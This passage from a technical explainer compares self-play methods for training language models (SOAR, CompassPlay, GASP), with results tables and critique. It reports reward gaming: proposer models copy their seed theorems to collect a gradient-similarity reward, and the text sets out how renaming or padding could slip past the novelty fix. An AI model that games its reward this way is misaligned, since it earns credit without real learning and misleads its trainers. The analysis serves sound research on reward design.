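But progress is harder to measure than error. Suppose a predictor shifts its prediction a tenth of the way towards each new frame of static. Its error on that frame falls by a tenth, so the agent earns a progress reward, although the next frame is just as unpredictable. Bhaskara and Wang also note that a single before-and-after comparison is noisy. They train a second network to estimate how much error will remain at the end of training, and subtract that estimate from the current error. For self-play, a simpler safeguard is to measure improvement on problems the solver has not just practised.

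### SOAR: train a copy and test it

Sundaram, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Models to Teach Themselves*, did this with maths problems that a three-billion-parameter Llama model had failed in all 128 attempts. Their system, SOAR, starts with two copies of the model, a proposer and a solver. Each round has four steps:

1. The proposer writes 256 questions with answers, and the system divides them into four sets of 64.
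2. Copies of the solver train on each set for about ten steps. The system does this four times per set, because short training runs give variable results.
3. Each trained copy attempts 64 of the hard problems. A set's reward is the average accuracy of its four copies minus the solver's accuracy before training.
4. Every question in the set earns that reward. The system then discards the copies, unless the average reward over three rounds has passed one percentage point. In that case, a copy trained on the best set becomes the new solver.

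The proposer never sees the hard problems. In early experiments, the researchers put sample questions in its prompt, and it often just copied them.

To test the trained proposers, the researchers trained new solvers on the hard problems together with 128 questions from each proposer. The table shows the percentage of held-out hard problems that the solvers got right at least once in 32 attempts. HARP and OlympiadBench are collections of competition problems.

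| Added to the hard problems | MATH | HARP | OlympiadBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 9.6 | 8.2 | 6.9 |
| Questions from proposers with a difficulty reward | 14.1 | 9.6 | 9.1 |
| Questions from SOAR proposers | 19.1 | 11.2 | 9.0 and 11.1 |
| 128 human-written MATH problems | 21.8 | 11.9 | 14.6 |

No proposer was trained for progress on OlympiadBench, so the scores there measure transfer. The two SOAR scores come from proposers trained for progress on MATH and HARP, respectively, and only the HARP version transferred better than the difficulty reward.

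The scores varied a lot between runs, with a standard deviation on MATH of 3.7 points for SOAR and 7.5 for the difficulty reward. One of the three proposers trained with the difficulty reward wrote questions that led to little or no progress on any test. Questions from the difficulty-reward proposers were also more repetitive. A standard diversity measure, which estimates the number of distinct ideas in 128 questions, gave 35 for the untrained model, 32 and 35 for SOAR, and 11 for the difficulty reward.

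SOAR's questions helped more than the difficulty reward's, even though fewer of their answers were correct (36.5% compared with 55.5%, with Claude as judge). This doesn't show that wrong answers are harmless, because these solvers also trained on real problems with correct answers, whereas R-Zero's solver trained entirely on its own majority votes.

Each SOAR run used 32 high-end GPUs for 48 to 60 hours, or roughly 1,500 to 1,900 GPU-hours, to train a small model. The sixteen training runs in each round produce only four reward values. These values are coarse, because one extra correct answer out of 64 raises a copy's accuracy by 1.6 points, more than the threshold for replacing the solver. The last row of the table suggests that this much compute is worthwhile only when easier human-written problems aren't available.

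### CompassPlay: estimate progress from gradients

*CompassPlay* replaces these trial runs with a calculation for each task. The designers first choose reference problems with known solutions. The reference loss L is lower when the solver assigns those solutions higher probability. Its gradient with respect to the solver's parameters θ, g_ref, points in the direction that increases L fastest.

The system then computes the same kind of gradient, g, for a verified solution to the proposed task. A small training step on that solution would change the parameters from θ to θ − ηg, where η is the step size. The resulting fall in the reference loss is

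L(θ) − L(θ − ηg) ≈ η (g · g_ref).

This first-order approximation treats the loss as linear, so it is accurate only for small steps. The inner product g · g_ref multiplies the matching components of the two gradients and adds the results. It is positive if training on the task would help with the reference problems, and negative if it would hurt.

The inner product also grows with the length of g. A proposer could therefore earn more from tasks with longer gradients, even if they were no more relevant. To prevent this, CompassPlay divides by both lengths and uses the cosine of the angle between the gradients as the reward:

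reward = (g · g_ref) / (‖g‖ ‖g_ref‖).

For an invented solver with only two parameters, let g_ref be (3, 4), which has length 5.

| Task | Gradient g | Inner product | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant, short gradient | (0.6, 0.8) | 5 | 1 |
| Partly relevant, long gradient | (10, 0) | 30 | 0.6 |
| Unrelated | (4, −3) | 0 | 0 |
| Harmful | (−3, −4) | −25 | −1 |

The inner product is six times larger for the partly relevant task, while the cosine is higher for the relevant one. The cosine isn't simply a better estimate of progress, because with a step size of 0.01, one step on the partly relevant task would lower the reference loss by about 0.30, and one on the relevant task by only 0.05. Using the cosine blocks a possible shortcut, but it also removes real differences in how much a task changes the solver.

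In a comparison with one run of each, the cosine scored higher than the inner product over the last quarter of training, by an average of 2.3 points on coding and 3.0 on maths. The inner product had led on maths for much of the run.

CompassPlay still filters by solve rate, giving the cosine reward only to tasks that the solver sometimes solves and sometimes fails. The gradient g is also an indirect guide to what the solver will learn. The solver trains by reinforcement learning on its own reasoning, but g comes from a supplied solution, which for a coding task is only the final answer. If the task is to trace a program that returns 322, g reflects how to make "322" more likely, not how to trace the program, which is the skill the solver could reuse on other tasks.

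The researchers also tried estimating both gradients from the solver's own attempts. In single runs, this took 161 GPU-hours instead of 93 and gave lower accuracy at equal compute.

### What the difficulty reward adds

The coding experiment uses the Absolute Zero setup with a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model. All the training tasks are programs, but the reference problems are 32 maths problems from MATH, and the proposer never sees them. The table gives average accuracy in percent on three coding and five maths tests over the last quarter of training.

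| Proposer's reward | Runs | Coding | Maths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 46.6 | 40.5 |
| None | 1 | 55.0 | 48.0 |
| Difficulty | 3 | 56.9 | 47.7 |
| Cosine | 3 | 58.4 | 50.4 |

Rewarding the proposer for difficulty raised coding scores by about two points compared with giving it no reward, and didn't raise maths scores. Most of the improvement came from training the solver. This fits the earlier ablations of Absolute Zero and Self-play SWE-RL, where rewarding difficulty also added little. Without a reward, the proposer still changed as the solver learned, because the two share parameters. There was only one run without the reward, so the two-point difference could partly be chance.

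The difficulty reward raised the compute for 200 steps only slightly, from 70 GPU-hours to 71, while CompassPlay took 95. When both methods had used 40 GPU-hours, CompassPlay was behind on coding and maths, but at 69 GPU-hours it led by 1.0 point on coding and 0.7 on maths.

CompassPlay's advantage over the difficulty reward is clearer on coding than on maths. If the runs are independent, the coding gain of 1.5 points is about 3.5 times its standard error, while the maths gain of 2.7 points is only about 1.5 times. The maths gain also isn't evidence of transfer to an unplanned skill. The researchers describe maths as outside the training domain, which is true of the tasks, but the reward steered the proposer towards MATH problems, and one of the five tests comes from the same collection. The coding gain is more surprising because no reference problem covered coding.

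The researchers also built their own version of SOAR and ran it once. After 20 rounds and 109 GPU-hours, it scored 42.2% on coding and 33.2% on maths, below the untrained model. They had no public code and changed the method in five ways to fit their system. Their run was also shorter than the original runs, which lasted up to 200 rounds. It still shows how little information SOAR's reward can carry, since the 256 tasks in each round received only two to four distinct reward values.

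### When the proposer can see the reference

A second experiment moved CompassPlay to Lean and used the same 3,323 target theorems as Bailey and colleagues. The proposer and solver were separate seven-billion-parameter models, and every version of the system ran only once.

This time, the system showed the proposer a *seed*, a target that the solver had already proved, and the proposer wrote a new theorem. The reference gradient came from the solver's own proof of the seed instead of an outside reference solution. Since the proposer was rewarded for matching that gradient and could see the seed, the easiest approach was to write the seed again.

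The model learned to copy its seed statements. A conjecture counted as a copy if its overlap with the seed was above 0.8. Overlap is the number of distinct symbols and words that two statements share, divided by the number that appear in either. Copies made up 96% of eligible conjectures by round 75. With a difficulty reward, copies had fallen below 1% by round 40. A separate check at round 39 found that 77.5% of the conjectures were identical to their seeds once the names of theorems and variables were standardised.

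These copies were provable, and the solver proved them in only some attempts, so they passed both Lean and the solve-rate filter. This was possible because the seeds were already solved. A copy of an unproved target, like those that Bailey and colleagues put in their prompts, would have received no reward even without their guide model. CompassPlay can't use unsolved theorems in the same way because it needs a proof to compute the reference gradient.

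The remedy was to multiply the cosine by a novelty factor:

reward = cosine × (1 − overlap with the seed).

An exact copy now earns zero reward. At round 40, only 1.0% of conjectures were pure renames, and the measured copy rate stayed below 0.5% from round 60 to round 150.

Because the factor compares symbols rather than meaning, some disguised copies could still earn a high reward. For example, renaming the variables in the seed `x^2 + y^2 >= 2*x*y` gives `a^2 + b^2 >= 2*a*b`. Counting `>=` as one symbol, the two statements share five of their nine distinct symbols, so their overlap is 0.56 and the factor is 0.44. If the cosine is 0.95, the renamed copy earns 0.42, while a new theorem with a cosine of 0.5 and an overlap of 0.5 earns only 0.25.

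Renaming lowers the overlap less on longer statements, where most symbols stay the same. In the copying run, at least 88% of the pure renames still had an overlap above 0.8, so the factor would have removed most of their reward. Padding could disguise a copy better. If the proposer adds an irrelevant "or" clause with seven new symbols to the seed above, the overlap falls to 0.5, but the solver can ignore the clause and reuse the old proof. The factor also measures overlap with only the current seed, so the proposer could repeat a theorem from an earlier round.

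Some disguised copies got through. At round 40, 4.5% of the conjectures were near copies once the names were standardised, but only 1.5% had an overlap above 0.8 in their original wording. The difficulty reward also produced some near copies (2.5%), so the excess was small. But the reported check on renaming covers only this early round, and the later figures are based on the original wording, so they miss some renamed copies.

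With the novelty factor, CompassPlay took 93 rounds to prove as many targets as the difficulty reward did in 150, and used 40% fewer GPU-hours. At round 150 it led by 21 targets, or 0.6% of the total. This small lead saved many rounds because progress was very slow by then. CompassPlay needed the last 57 rounds to go from about 2,010 targets to 2,031.

The results are similarly close when one factor is removed from the reward. Averaged over rounds 15 to 115, the run with the combined reward solved 13.6 more targets than the run with the difficulty reward. The run with cosine alone solved 3.1 more, despite the copying, and the run with novelty alone solved 7.9 fewer. These results suggest that novelty helps only when combined with relevance, but single runs can't establish differences this small.

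### GASP: hard targets in the prompt

A target can also guide the proposer through its prompt while the reward still depends on difficulty. In *GASP*, Jana, Sancaktar and colleagues (2026) built on Absolute Zero and used the same seven-billion-parameter Qwen model. They chose 146 target problems, called *goalposts*, from 601 programming-contest problems. They kept a problem only if the original model, three ordinary reinforcement learning runs and the released Absolute Zero model all failed it in 100 attempts at every checkpoint tested. They then used one more training run to find and remove any that could still be learned directly.

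The proposer reads a goalpost and writes an easier version, the *lemma*, which the solver must get right in 30% to 70% of ten attempts. It then writes a harder version of the lemma, the *lift*, which must have a solve rate of 10% to 50%. The prompt for the lift omits the goalpost so that the proposer builds on what the solver can do instead of copying details from the goalpost. The system also uses an embedding model to reject tasks that are more than 0.95 similar to earlier ones. Without this filter, tasks became repetitive in some runs and results varied more.

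In one goalpost problem, each dish has a sweetness and a saltiness, and there is a limit on the total of each. The lemma keeps only one limit, and the lift restores the other, which brings the solver close to the original problem. Another goalpost problem is to find how far a person in iron armour can walk on a grid before magnets hold them in place. Its lemma is to find the largest open area in a maze, and the lift adds diagonal moves, which make the maze harder but have nothing to do with magnets.

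The table shows the percentage of 216 newer contest problems solved.

| Training | One attempt | At least one of 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.6 | 29.7 |
| Absolute Zero | 17.5 | 31.2 |
| GASP | 18.3 | 33.7 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning on the 601 problems | 18.9 | 33.1 |
| GASP and the 601 problems | 19.9 | 34.5 |

GASP's 2.5-point lead over Absolute Zero equals between five and six of the 216 problems. Jana and colleagues compared the average of three GASP runs with a single Absolute Zero model. They also chose each GASP run's best checkpoint by its score on these same problems, which tends to inflate the result.

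Across its three runs, GASP solved 11 goalposts that every earlier model had failed. It counted a goalpost as solved if any of 100 attempts succeeded at any checkpoint, and many goalposts solved at one checkpoint were not solved at the next. A version that wrote only one task per goalpost, with a target solve rate of 30%, also solved 11. A version with a 10% target solved two. Tasks of medium difficulty therefore seem to have mattered more here than the two-stage design.

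Jana and colleagues acknowledge that nothing checks whether a lemma or lift leads towards its goalpost. The model often copies a problem's story but misses its underlying idea, or makes a task harder only by adding constraints.

### What fixed targets leave out

All three methods again depend on human-written problems. SOAR needs hard problems with answers, GASP needs hard problems with tests, and CompassPlay's coding version needs only 32 worked solutions. Someone who can collect these can often collect easier problems too, and in the SOAR experiments, 128 easier problems were at least as useful as the generated questions.

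Targets also limit which tasks the proposer is rewarded for exploring. In the two-parameter example, the unrelated task has a cosine of zero even if it teaches a valuable skill that no reference problem needs. A skill that the targets do need can also go unrewarded if it helps only later. For example, a solver might need to learn new notation before it can use a theorem, but practicing the notation alone might not improve its score within SOAR's ten training steps or lower CompassPlay's reference loss after one step.

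A fixed set of targets becomes less informative as the solver improves. SOAR can't measure further gains on problems that the solver always gets right. The problem is less obvious in CompassPlay, because the cosine ignores the length of the reference gradient. Once the solver has learned most of what it can from the reference solutions, that gradient may be short and its direction mostly noise, but the rewards can be as large as before. Jana and colleagues suggest replacing targets as the solver reaches them, but don't specify how to choose the new ones.
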